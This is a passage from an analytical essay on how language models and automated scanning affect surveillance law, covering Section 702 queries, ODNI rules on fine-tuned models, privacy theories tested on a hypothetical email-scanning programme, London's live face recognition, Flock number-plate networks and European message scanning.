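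The agencies could fix part of this by classifying each query by its results. Software could check each answer for information about Americans before the analyst sees it, and hold any answer that contains some until a lawyer approves. A dispute over a much simpler tool has already pushed the government in this direction. The FBI had a dropdown menu that let agents narrow their search results to particular participants, including Americans. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that officials did not originally treat this as a new query, but the Justice Department has since decided that it is one, and the FBI now records and restricts it accordingly. A follow-up request to a chatbot, such as "only the ones in Ohio", narrows results in the same way.

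The FBI's falling count of known violations also left out searches made through the menu, because nobody tracked them. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, testified in January that the FBI had not obtained lawyers' approval for these searches or recorded its reasons for them, both of which the law required.

### Masked names and the five-year limit

Masking works only if readers can't tell who "USP1" is. An analyst can give a model a dozen reports that mention USP1's job, travel and relatives, and ask it to identify the person. Lermen and colleagues' results with redacted interviews suggest that this will sometimes work. The agency would have no unmasking request on file. It could log the prompts and search them for such questions, but a model might also name the person when answering a different question. If the model guesses wrong, the analyst has an innocent person's name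 in mind, again with no record of how it got there.

The five-year retention limit is vulnerable because it covers information that nobody has judged useful, and a model can write a plausible foreign intelligence justification for keeping almost any message. A model could produce 240 justifications in minutes, while an official who spent two minutes reviewing each would need an eight-hour day. The official could sign them in batches, but the signature would then be weak evidence that anyone had reviewed them. Analysts may also choose to keep more data in the hope that a later model will find something in it. The limit would stay in force, but less and less data would be deleted under it.

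Just Security adds that the tools are unreliable, and doubts that language models can meet intelligence standards, which require finished reports to cite sources that a reader can check. That doubt is justified for a model answering from memory. A system that retrieves messages and links each claim to one of them does better, because the reader can open the email about the vans, though the email still does not prove that the teacher organised anything. Predictions are even harder to check. If a model flags someone as dangerous and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else stopped the attack.

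### Rules for records and models that learn

An agency can also train a model on its data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new documents, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, issued interim guidance on how Executive Order 12333 applies to these models.

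Feldman describes two main rules for American intelligence agencies that use AI models. An agency that buys a model has generally not collected the data the model learned from, unless it can access that data in its original form, is authorised to do so and intends to. An agency that fine-tunes a model on protected data, such as information about Americans, must follow its usual rules on using, querying, keeping and sharing that data. Prompts to the model may then count as queries. If the data came from FISA surveillance, the agency must consult the Justice Department and ODNI before fine-tuning.

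Feldman approves of the first rule but thinks the second makes no sense, because the usual rules assume separate records. If an agency has to delete a document after five years, it cannot remove the document's influence from the weights of a model trained on it, so it might have to throw away the whole model. Officers may normally share only the information about Americans that a colleague needs, but they cannot share only part of a model. Rules on queries assume a search that retrieves stored records, but a prompt makes a model generate new text.

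Feldman expects cautious lawyers to respond by avoiding fine-tuning. Agencies would then buy commercial models that they cannot inspect, or connect a model to a separate database that it consults for each answer. With the second arrangement, the existing rules can still apply to the records, but it can be slower and may work less well. Feldman wants the rules to apply to what a user sees, and proposes exempting models that pass tests showing they do not reveal protected information. This is close to the observability theory, which also depends only on a model's output.

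The main objection is that models memorise some of their training data, especially passages that are repeated or unusual. Feldman accepts this, and answers that engineers can add noise during training, filter the output and test the model for leaks. These measures help, but intelligence data is a difficult case. A target's phone number may appear in thousands of intercepted messages, and models memorise that kind of repetition. The noise usually hides the influence of any single document, so it protects a person much less when they appear in hundreds. A filter that removes names would also miss a description that fits only one teacher in Ohio.

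Feldman is right that nobody can sensibly apply a deletion deadline to a set of weights. But for the teacher, a model that has learned about her from intercepted emails and can answer questions about her serves the same purpose as a database. An exemption would make sense if the tests asked for such facts in many different ways and the agency retrained the model often enough for old data to drop out. ODNI promised to review its guidance every six months but had published no revision by the time Feldman wrote.

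### What counts as domestic surveillance

Government agencies also buy data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data that included Americans, and that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant. It kept the Americans' data in a separate database, which staff had been allowed to search five times in two and a half years. This data counts as collected under the 2016 definition because the agency has received it, so the internal rules apply. Whether *Chatrie* adds a constitutional limit remains open. The five searches show that officials can keep a query rule strict when they want to, but the number is a poor measure of how much they learned, since a single search could use a model to sort every phone by its owner's home.

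The government does not regard such purchases, or its foreign intelligence programmes, as "mass domestic surveillance", according to Just Security. The foreign intelligence programmes fall outside the term because they do not target Americans, no matter how many Americans' messages they collect. The phrase became important in the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one.

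Even if the government had agreed, the promise's effect would have depended on the definition. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* points out that Anthropic still supports the use of its models for foreign intelligence. On the government's reading, a model that found the teacher in the Berlin activist's emails would be doing foreign intelligence work. To protect her, a ban would have to be defined by whose messages the model reads, whoever the target is.

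### Section 702 in December 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after Congress failed to agree on changes to it and on an intelligence nomination. Collection has continued because the surveillance court approved another year of it on 17 March, and the law keeps that approval in force for the full year. Savage and Barnes (2026) reported that the programme can therefore operate until March 2027 and that companies must still hand over data.

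The judge who gave that approval also objected to tools that the CIA, FBI and NSA use to sift the raw data. According to a person familiar with the matter, the problem was filters that let analysts narrow their results. The ruling is secret. In September the administration missed the legal deadline for releasing it, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Laperruque (2026) was still asking for it at the end of October in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* Congress is therefore debating the query rules without the most recent ruling on software that helps analysts search.

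The Attorney General and the heads of ODNI and the CIA wrote to Congress in November to ask it to bring the law back. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November it was still unclear whether they would succeed. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes this as an attempt to act before a new Democratic majority takes over and probably reforms the programme.

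The main dispute is whether agents should need a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about Americans. ODNI (2026) reports that 63% of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA. That is a strong argument for keeping the programme, but it does not show how much of the value comes from searches for Americans, the only searches a warrant rule would affect.

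The wording of a warrant rule matters a great deal once analysts use language models. If the rule covers only searches that use an American's name or address, the question about the demonstration needs no warrant. In a one-page summary, the Brennan Center calls for a warrant before agents access Americans' incidentally collected messages, which would cover the teacher's email however the analyst found it. That rule is harder to comply with because the analyst does not know in advance that the answer will involve an American. The system would have to recognise her messages and hold them back until a judge had ruled, and it would sometimes fail because an email address does not show its owner's nationality.

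## Arguments over whether unseen machine analysis invades privacy

The dispute over a warrant rule for Section 702 rests on the assumption, shared by many lawyers and philosophers, that an American loses privacy when an agent searches for her messages or reads them. Others think she loses something as soon as a machine reads them, or as soon as the government has a machine that could. A hypothetical surveillance programme helps to distinguish these views.

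Suppose a government runs a model over every email in the country, 500 million a day, to check for a published list of phrases that people use to arrange illegal gun sales. The model sends matching messages to an officer and immediately deletes the rest. At first, it does little more than a keyword filter. Of the 600 messages it reports each day, 100 come from real sellers and 500 are false alerts, or one false alert per million emails.

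In 1995, after hackers routed attacks through Harvard University's email system, American prosecutors obtained a wiretap order to have computers inspect all email on the university's network for data that met set criteria. According to *Computer Programs Are People, Too*, an article in The Nation by the philosopher Samir Chopra, the US attorney maintained that inspecting millions of personal messages this way violated nobody's privacy.

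### Exposure to a human reader

The best-known statement of that position is *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (Posner, 2005), in which Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended the NSA's surveillance of Americans without court orders. He wrote that collection and processing by machine "cannot, as such, invade privacy" because a computer is not a sentient being. He thought the sifting even protected people, since it kept officers from reading most of the data. The following year, in a passage that Young (2006) quotes, he imagined computers scanning all electronic communications and passing the suspicious ones to an intelligence officer.

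The argument assumes that losing privacy means somebody comes to know something about you, and that software cannot know anything. If both are true, only the people whose messages reach the officer lose privacy under the gun programme. Even then, at 500 false alerts a day, officers read more than 180,000 innocent emails a year.

Orin Kerr put the idea in legal terms in a 2005 Harvard Law Review article, arguing that a search of computer data happens when the data is exposed to human observation, for instance on a screen. His *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) applies this to scans of huge databases. Kerr argues that judges should look mainly at the filter setting and ask what the output reveals, expressly or implicitly, however much data passes through. In his brief in *Chatrie*, he compared a filter to a key, since someone whose key doesn't turn in a lock has not seen what is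 behind the door.

Kerr is right to include what a scan reveals implicitly, because the absence of a report can be informative. For example, if 40% of a population criticise the government in their emails and a model detects 90% of them with hardly any false alerts, the chance that a person it does not report is a critic drops from 40% to about 6%. A scan for illegal gun sales reveals next to nothing about the people it does not report, because hardly anybody sells illegal guns.

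Tokson (2011), in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, used the exposure argument to protect people from the government. Under the third-party doctrine, emails could lose constitutional protection because they all pass through a company's software. Tokson argued that the doctrine should not apply to information that reaches only automated systems, because people lose no privacy when that happens. Anyone who accepts this argument needs another reason to object when the police use their own software to read emails.

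Bambauer (2024) gives the fullest recent defence of machine scanning in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*. Her "filtered dragnets" start from a crime and look for the person responsible. They disclose data only with at least probable cause, and they hold back irrelevant details. She argues that such systems intrude less than ordinary detective work, in which officers stop cars, question people and search the homes of suspects who turn out to be innocent. They might also solve more crimes, since American police clear only 42% of reported violent crimes and less than 15% of property crimes. The gun programme would probably fail her probable cause test, since only one in six of its reports is right.

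Critics have attacked both of Posner's premises. Outside the Beltway's *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* quotes the law professor Daniel Solove, who pointed to a 2004 ruling in which Posner himself said that disclosing a medical record can invade a patient's privacy even if nobody could learn whose it is. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because people would have read those records. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier also rejects the idea that monitoring counts only when a person looks, citing GCHQ's collection of millions of webcam images from Yahoo users. A defender of the exposure view can reply that GCHQ had the images and could look at them later, whereas the gun programme deletes what it does not report.

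An essay published by the ACLU makes a better objection. It argues that an eavesdropper's intelligence matters because it determines how much he picks up and how useful that information is, and that the same is true of software.

Philosophers often describe the disagreement as between access and control. On an access account, a woman loses privacy when someone obtains information about her and can understand it. On a control account, she loses privacy when she can no longer decide who obtains that information. If a neighbour secretly copies her front-door key and never uses it, she has lost control but nobody has learned anything. The control account seems to better explain why she would be angry. But it also implies that she loses privacy whenever she sends an email, because she cannot stop the recipient from forwarding it.

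### Power that nobody has used

The neighbour with the copied key has power over her whether or not he uses it. Political philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, hold that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if he treats her kindly. On this view, the gun programme can harm people whose emails no officer ever reads, because officials could learn what they wrote by changing its list. The German judges in the 2018 number-plate case had a related concern about people who must pass a check before they may go on their way.

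Posner accepted that officials might use private information to blackmail or intimidate political opponents, but he thought the danger more remote than ever because the American government leaked so much that nobody could hide such abuse for long. History only partly supports his confidence in leaks. Tokson recounts that the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King for years, spread details of his private life and tried to induce him to kill himself. The public learned the full story only in the 1970s, after King's death.

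Bambauer also thinks power is the real danger, although she sees almost no threat to privacy. American law has many crimes and harsh punishments, and prosecutors choose whom to charge. People live with this because the police detect so little crime. If a machine detected nearly every crime, almost anyone could face prison and would depend on officials' mercy. Justice William Brennan raised a similar fear in 1984, when he imagined police driving through a neighbourhood with a device that could detect which homes contained cocaine. Bambauer would allow filtered dragnets if police used them even-handedly and arrested people only for serious wrongdoing. She admits this would require a "seismic shift" in constitutional law.

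Better models make her argument stronger because it does not depend on false alerts. Its practical weakness is that the scanning could arrive long before any reform of the criminal law.

In *Rethinking Privacy*, Simon replies to such fears that slippery-slope arguments work against virtually any law enforcement, since a police force with guns could misuse them too. This is a good answer to someone who objects to every power that officials might abuse, but the republican objection applies only to power that nobody else can check. If only a judge can change the published list of phrases, and outsiders can confirm which list the model uses, officials have much less power over the people whose emails it scans. The gun programme might then be acceptable on the power account.

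### Obstacles and capacity

Reading 500 million emails a day, at half a minute each, would take about 520,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A model could process them for $25,000 a day, assuming 200 tokens per email and a price of $0.25 per million tokens.

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls a physical or technological barrier latent if it exists only because something is still difficult or expensive, as with the cost of those readers. A fence, by contrast, is an explicit barrier. Surden argues that society relies on latent barriers to protect privacy much as it relies on law, so when technology removes one, people lose protection even though no rule has changed. For the gun programme, this argument gives lawmakers a reason to replace the missing barrier with a rule, even if officers read only 600 messages a day.

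It is hard to decide which barriers deserve replacing. Before DNA matching, the difficulty of identifying murderers was also a latent barrier, and few people want it back. Kerr has argued elsewhere that judges tend to tighten the Fourth Amendment when the government gains a new surveillance power, to restore the earlier balance between privacy and security. Bambauer answers that filtered dragnets leave no such balance to restore, because they improve both. But they improve privacy only if privacy depends on what officers read, so her answer will not persuade anyone who rejects the exposure account.

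Gray and Citron (2013), in *The Right to Quantitative Privacy*, focus on the technology rather than the individual investigation. They would apply the Fourth Amendment from the start to the use of any technology that can support broad programmes of continuous and indiscriminate surveillance. Police could still use it, on terms that balance privacy against the need to fight crime. This avoids the mosaic theory's problem of deciding how many days of observation are too many. In a passage that barnoldlaw (2013) quotes, they argue that lawmakers and judges should concentrate on the "specter of a surveillance state" rather than on particular individuals' intellectual privacy.

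On their account, the gun programme needs constitutional justification from the day it starts, even if the model never makes a mistake and nobody changes the list. The test was easier to apply when the capacity belonged to specialised equipment such as drones. The same language model can now correct a clerk's spelling or read a nation's mail, so a rule covering every capable model would cover a large share of office software. A sensible rule would instead cover the combination of a model and a feed of other people's messages.

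### Changing one fact at a time

The accounts diverge further when the programme changes. Each of the last three columns changes only one fact about the original programme.

| Account | Fixed list of phrases | More capable model | List that officials can change overnight | Model that acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Only people whose emails reach an officer lose privacy | Same, unless the model counts as understanding | Same, until new reports arrive | Strictly, nobody loses privacy |
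| Power | Acceptable if outsiders control the list | Needs closer control | Unacceptable | Unacceptable unless people can appeal |
| Obstacles | Needs a rule to replace the lost barrier | Needs a stricter rule | Needs a rule on changing the list | Needs a rule requiring human decisions |
| Capacity | Needs constitutional limits | Same | Same | Same, with stricter terms |

Suppose officials replace the phrase list with an instruction to report anyone arranging an illegal gun sale. A capable model could now catch a seller who writes, "The thing your uncle asked about is ready." Posner's argument still works if privacy depends on sentience, but it is harder to defend if privacy depends on understanding, since this software can summarise a letter and explain the joke in it. In his brief, Kerr calls the filters he has in mind "dumb". A phrase list's matches are predictable, whereas nobody can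 be sure beforehand which emails a model will pick out. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, Kerr leaves AI-based searches out of his account, but his abstract lists them among the applications he evaluates.

Suppose an official adds phrases about joining a protest march to the list, which requires no new equipment or staff. Under the exposure account, nobody has lost anything until a report reaches an officer, and Kerr would judge the new filter setting separately. Under the power account, the change alters the verdict completely, because the same machine can now search for the government's opponents whenever an official likes.

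If people had been doing the reading, the government would have had to give the new instruction to 520,000 of them, and some would have refused or called a newspaper. Posner was relying on such people when he said that abuses would leak. In *Peeping HALs*, the law professor Ryan Calo observes that AI threatens privacy by replacing people at various stages of surveillance. Each replacement also removes someone who could report abuse, so Posner's safeguard weakens as the machines he defends improve.

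Finally, suppose the phrase list stays the same but no officer receives the reports, and the model itself cancels the gun licences and freezes the bank accounts of the people it flags. A sports shooter loses her licence because of a joke in an email that no person has read. A strict defender of the exposure account can say that she has suffered an unjust penalty but no loss of privacy. That is coherent, but it has the odd consequence that a government could reduce its privacy violations from 600 a day to none by removing the officers, the only people who could have noticed the joke. The American surveillance court avoided this result for Section 702 by treating a machine's own use of the data as a query.

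In *Schrödinger's Robot* (2019), Ian Kerr (not the Kerr of the exposure account) argues that machines can diminish privacy without any human involvement. He holds that a system has the kind of awareness that matters to privacy law if it forms reliable beliefs about people and acts on those beliefs in ways that affect their lives. This explains the shooter's case well, but it is less clear how it applies to the original programme, in which the model can only forward a message.

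Chopra (2014) would go further and treat a program as the legal agent of whoever deploys it, so the government could not disclaim responsibility for what its software does. That would probably condemn even the original programme. *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?* reproduces a letter in which a friend of Chopra's objects that the law already regards a dog's sniff as less harmful than a search by people. Agency law would also need a limit, or an email company would count as knowing everything its spam filter has scanned.

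A narrower response is to require a person to be involved at the moment of enforcement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* proposes that judges give substantial weight to whether there is a "human in the loop" and whether civilians oversee the programme. Gray writes in *Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* that many systems that monitor people already have the authority to act. An officer who approves 600 licence cancellations a day without opening the emails would satisfy the rule without protecting anyone, so the person would need time and a reason to disagree.

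### How people behave when they think they are watched

If people censor themselves because a machine might report them, the exposure account misses a harm to people whose data no human sees. The best-known evidence is Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia, which followed monthly views of 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism from the start of 2012 to August 2014. Views had risen to about 3 million a month just before Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA became public in June 2013, and fell to about 2.2 million within two months. Views of the less sensitive articles that Penney used for comparison did not show the same pattern.

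Penney's study could not show why any individual stopped reading. Interest in terrorism may already have been unusually high after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, in which case part of the fall was a return to normal. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar decline in a separate analysis of Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. After the disclosures, people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Both studies measured reactions to news about surveillance in general, so neither separates fear of software from fear of human analysts.

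Experiments give researchers more control but use artificial situations. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) asked 255 people how willing they would be to comment on an invented Facebook post about American air strikes, after reminding some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made people who considered surveillance justified less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them. Stoycheff did not test whether people actually commented less.

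Studies comparing human and machine observers have produced conflicting results. Tokson (2011) concluded from a survey of internet users and other evidence that people sharply distinguish between disclosing information to a person and to an automated system. At the time, most people's experience of automated reading probably came from spam filters and advertisements. In a series of experiments, Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast (2021) found that people were more willing to have their behaviour tracked by technology than by humans because they expected less judgement.

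Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) found the opposite in four experiments with almost 1,200 participants. People who recalled, experienced or imagined monitoring by an algorithm generally felt less autonomy than those with a human monitor, and criticised the monitoring more. In two experiments they also did worse at coming up with ideas. The reaction was weaker when the monitoring was meant to help them improve. The experiments concerned people whose work was being evaluated, so the result does not transfer directly to a government that reads email. But it casts doubt on Posner's assumption that people have nothing to mind if the watcher is a machine.

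How a model interacts with people may matter as much as the fact that it is a machine. In an earlier article on simulated people, Calo reports that merely believing someone else is present causes psychological arousal, and that an interface can change what people search for or say. A chatty assistant that mentions last week's emails might therefore inhibit people more than a filter that silently reports their emails to the police.

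These studies cannot settle the argument about power, because people react only to surveillance they know about. If the government kept the gun programme secret, nobody would change their behaviour, and officials would have more power than if they published the list. People may also get used to surveillance they know about. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that the law ignores small intrusions that people find merely "creepy", which helps make surveillance normal. If people get used to machines reading their mail, the expectation test from *Katz* could protect that mail less.

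## Police and platform systems in use

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tried live face recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020, according to the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The Met publishes yearly figures, and a court case has forced the release of more. There are also records of American number-plate networks and of the scanning of private messages in Europe, although campaigners and journalists had to work to obtain many of them.

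### A face recognition deployment in London

Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe how the Met's system works:

1. Officers draw up a watchlist, and the software computes an embedding from each person's picture.
2. Cameras film a "Zone of Recognition", the area in which they can capture reliable pictures of faces.
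3. The software computes an embedding for every face in the zone and scores its similarity to those on the list.
4. If a score passes the threshold, currently 0.64, trained officers compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person.
5. If no score passes it, the software deletes the embedding immediately and blurs the face on the operator's screen.

The Met deletes each watchlist within 24 hours and the video within 31 days.

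The Met's 2024 policy allows deployments in places with a lot of crime or where missing people are likely to be found, at threatened public events and critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that someone on the list will turn up. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each one on the number of crimes, the harm they did and how many days they occurred on. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for its police district. Because hexagons are compared only within their own district, even the safest district has hotspots.

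| Period | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 10 |
| Calendar year 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 1,010 | 12 by 10 October |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | Not in the published summaries |

The Croydon figures come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). They amount to about one arrest per 2,700 faces scanned, a slightly higher rate than the one in 3,500 for all of 2025.

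### The Met's safety case

The Met defends live facial recognition mainly by pointing to the people it has caught. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that over a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls, and that more than 1,000 of the 1,400 people arrested up to then had been charged or cautioned. The force's later *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* puts total arrests at more than 2,100. In Croydon, officers found a man wanted for rape and a woman who had missed a court date more than 20 years earlier, according to the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial*.

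These are real successes, and ordinary patrols had missed that woman for two decades. The evidence that the cameras cut crime in Croydon by 10.5% is weaker. The figure compares six months with the same months a year earlier, so other changes could explain the drop. One arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, or 2% of the period. They may have deterred people while switched off, but a comparison with similar town centres would be better evidence.

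Results also vary a lot. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. Police scanned roughly as many faces in Croydon, so the number of people scanned is a poor guide to how many the police will find.

Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objects that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The policy allows this because a watchlist can include people under court orders, such as a ban on approaching a victim, and an officer may stop them just to check that they are complying. Such checks may be a benefit or an extension of the system, depending on the order, and total arrests don't show which.

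### When the watchlist has 15,000 names

Like all live face recognition, the Met's system scans passers-by indiscriminately and compares their faces with a watchlist of specific people. The watchlist is therefore the main limit on the system, and it has become long. In 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the lists held between 13,419 and 19,199 people, compared with several hundred when South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges in Cardiff. On average, each deployment identified about nine of the 15,537 people on its list, or 0.06%.

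The Met had a reason to list each person, but not necessarily to expect them at that spot. The policy ties some names to the place. If a hotspot's main problem is theft, officers can add people the local command suspects of theft, but they can also add anyone in London suspected of a serious crime or wanted by a court. The Met's published schedule showed lists of identical size, so the claimants argued that the Met had reused one list in different places. The judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain the matching sizes, but they reached no conclusion because the claimants had not pleaded the point properly.

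Deleting the watchlist within a day protects the people on it but makes it harder to check later who was on it and why. The claimants had only the watchlists' sizes to work from.

A longer list also produces more false alerts. In tests by the National Physical Laboratory at a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly flagged one face in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the list and one in 6,000 with 10,000. The Met compensated by raising the threshold to 0.64 in July 2024. It had one false alert per 33,435 faces between January and early September of that year, and about one per 300,000 in the following year. The higher threshold also makes the software miss more wanted people. Nobody can count these misses from the street, because a wanted person the software fails to recognise looks like any other non-match.

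The Met has so far kept false alerts very rare despite the length of its watchlists, but the alerts have not been spread evenly by race. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. Ten cases are few, but if 40% of the passers-by had been Black and everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of eight or more of the ten being Black would have been only about 1 in 80. The laboratory's tests had found no statistically significant difference by race. Both results could be right, because if a watchlist contains many Black men, each Black man who walks past has more chances of resembling someone on it, even if the software recognises every face equally well.

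The Met stresses that it arrested nobody because of these alerts, and that officers spoke to those they stopped for under five minutes. Such figures can leave out what happens during a stop. In an earlier case, in February 2024, the system flagged Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, near London Bridge. It had mistaken him for his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He proved his identity with a photo of his passport on his phone.

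### The 2026 judgment

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued. The Met replaced its policy after a review and paid Thompson a settlement, and the two then challenged the new policy. They argued that it still gave officers too much freedom to choose where to scan, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law".

On 21 April 2026 the judges dismissed the claim. They found that the rules on why, whom and where worked together, and that a chain of command and a compulsory proportionality assessment prevented officers from acting on a whim. The Cardiff policies had lacked such clear limits.

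The parties disputed how much of London the police could choose from. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, calculated for the claimants that the police could choose sites in 85% of the Met's area, or 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The Met replied that hotspots cover 25% of London and that it could physically place cameras in only 7.6%. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. In their view, the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether the policy is lawful or arbitrary. As with Belgium's retention law, no court has said how large a targeted area can be.

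The ruling is narrower than the Met's announcement of a "significant and important victory" suggests. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that the claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality, so the judges did not weigh the scanning of 1.7 million faces against the arrests. They also refused to speculate about permanent cameras or a link to the city's ordinary street cameras. The claimants are raising money for an appeal.

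Some of what the judges set aside is already happening. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a news digest, lists reports that the Met would install permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December. According to SC Media, the Commissioner, Mark Rowley, also wants more AI analysis of street camera footage. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that 100 officers began a trial of handheld face recognition in November. In the trial, an officer picks one person to scan, so the collection is targeted, but people may find it hard to refuse. Each of these steps may have a good justification, but with vans the police could scan only where they had parked one, and that limit is disappearing without any change in the law.

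### American number-plate networks

American police have moved further from fixed lists. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, supplies thousands of police forces with cameras that photograph every passing car and record its plate, make, colour and features such as a roof rack. The software compares each plate with lists of stolen cars and wanted people and alerts officers to matches within seconds. Officers can also search past records, including those of other forces that have agreed to share them, by plate or by a description in ordinary words.

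Flock normally deletes records after 30 days, but state laws vary widely. Virginia has allowed 21 days since July 2025, while New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it leads to an arrest or matches a wanted vehicle. Police there can still use the cameras to find a stolen car, but not to look up where people were last week.

The 30-day limit protects drivers nobody takes an interest in during those 30 days. It does much less for someone the police are already watching. Alerts check each car as it passes, so they would work equally well with no retention. An officer who searches for the same plate every 30 days and saves the results needs only 13 searches to cover a year, and the saved copies follow the rules for case files. A model that wrote a line about each car before the deadline would leave a lasting record of every driver, as with the city's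 street video, though there is no public evidence that any police force does this.

Local limits also weaken when agencies can search each other's data. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media obtained a log from the police in Danville, Illinois, and found more than 4,000 searches by local and state police around the country that appeared to be for immigration enforcement. Many of the towns whose cameras were searched had never agreed to that use. In August 2025 Illinois's Secretary of State said an audit had found that Flock broke state law by giving federal border officers access to the state's data. Flock paused its federal pilot programmes.

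In the same month as the Danville report, 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal. The officer gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her safety. Records that emerged later showed that deputies had also opened an investigation into the death of the foetus.

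Some police misuse these systems for personal reasons. The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock to look up his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new partner's 64 times over about four months, giving false reasons. Every search was logged, but logging did not prevent the misuse.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, analysed about 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that over 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches related to protests. Some of these may have been proper, since a search for a car that hit a demonstrator would look much the same in the log as a search for the demonstrators. Crow's Nest lists a later report that an intelligence-sharing centre in Orange County told police to watch for suspicious behaviour by people who oppose Flock at council meetings.

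Plain-language search makes such logs harder to check. A search for a plate can be checked against a case, but a description like "white van with a ladder" fits many people's vehicles. Plain-language search also lets officers look for displays of opinion. In 2024 Wired magazine showed that a database run by another company, DRN, returned pictures of political bumper stickers and yard signs to anyone who searched for the words on them.

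Flock argues that its cameras find stolen cars, missing children and violent offenders quickly, and that its logs make police more accountable. It has claimed that its technology helps solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. That figure comes from its own study, which relied on information from police forces, and one of the academics involved later expressed doubts about it. The argument about logs is stronger, because without them nobody would know about Danville or Sedgwick. After the reports, Flock made officers choose a type of offence from a menu and added filters for searches that some states forbid. Officers can still get past a filter that blocks "immigration" by typing "investigation". Some places have decided that these safeguards are not enough. In October 2026, Ulster County, New York, barred its agencies from using Flock cameras, according to Crow's Nest.

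### Scanning private messages in Europe

Police choose whom to put on a watchlist, but platforms that scan messages for images of child sexual abuse compare every user's pictures with a list of files. To find known images, companies mostly use tools such as PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009. It shrinks a picture, removes the colour and turns the pattern of light and dark into a string of numbers called a perceptual hash. Resizing or compressing the picture barely changes the hash, so the tool can still recognise a copy.

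A classifier looks for new abuse images and has no such list. It estimates how likely a picture is to show abuse from the pictures in its training data. Grooming detection does the same with conversations. Both require judging what a message means, which people may disagree about.

| Method | Figure its makers or users report | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known images | 1 in 50 billion | Wrong matches per picture checked |
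| Classifying new images | 99.9% | Share of flagged pictures that are correct, at a setting that finds about 80% of abuse images |
| Detecting grooming in text | 88% | Share of flagged conversations that reviewers confirm |

The European Commission used these figures to support its 2022 proposal for a scanning law, but they measure different things. The first does not depend on how common abuse is, while the other two do, as in the example of the plotters. If people sent a billion pictures a day, hash matching would wrongly flag one about every 50 days. A classifier that made this mistake with one picture in 1,000 would do so a million times a day.

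Automated scanning can harm innocent people. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account, The New York Times reported in 2022.

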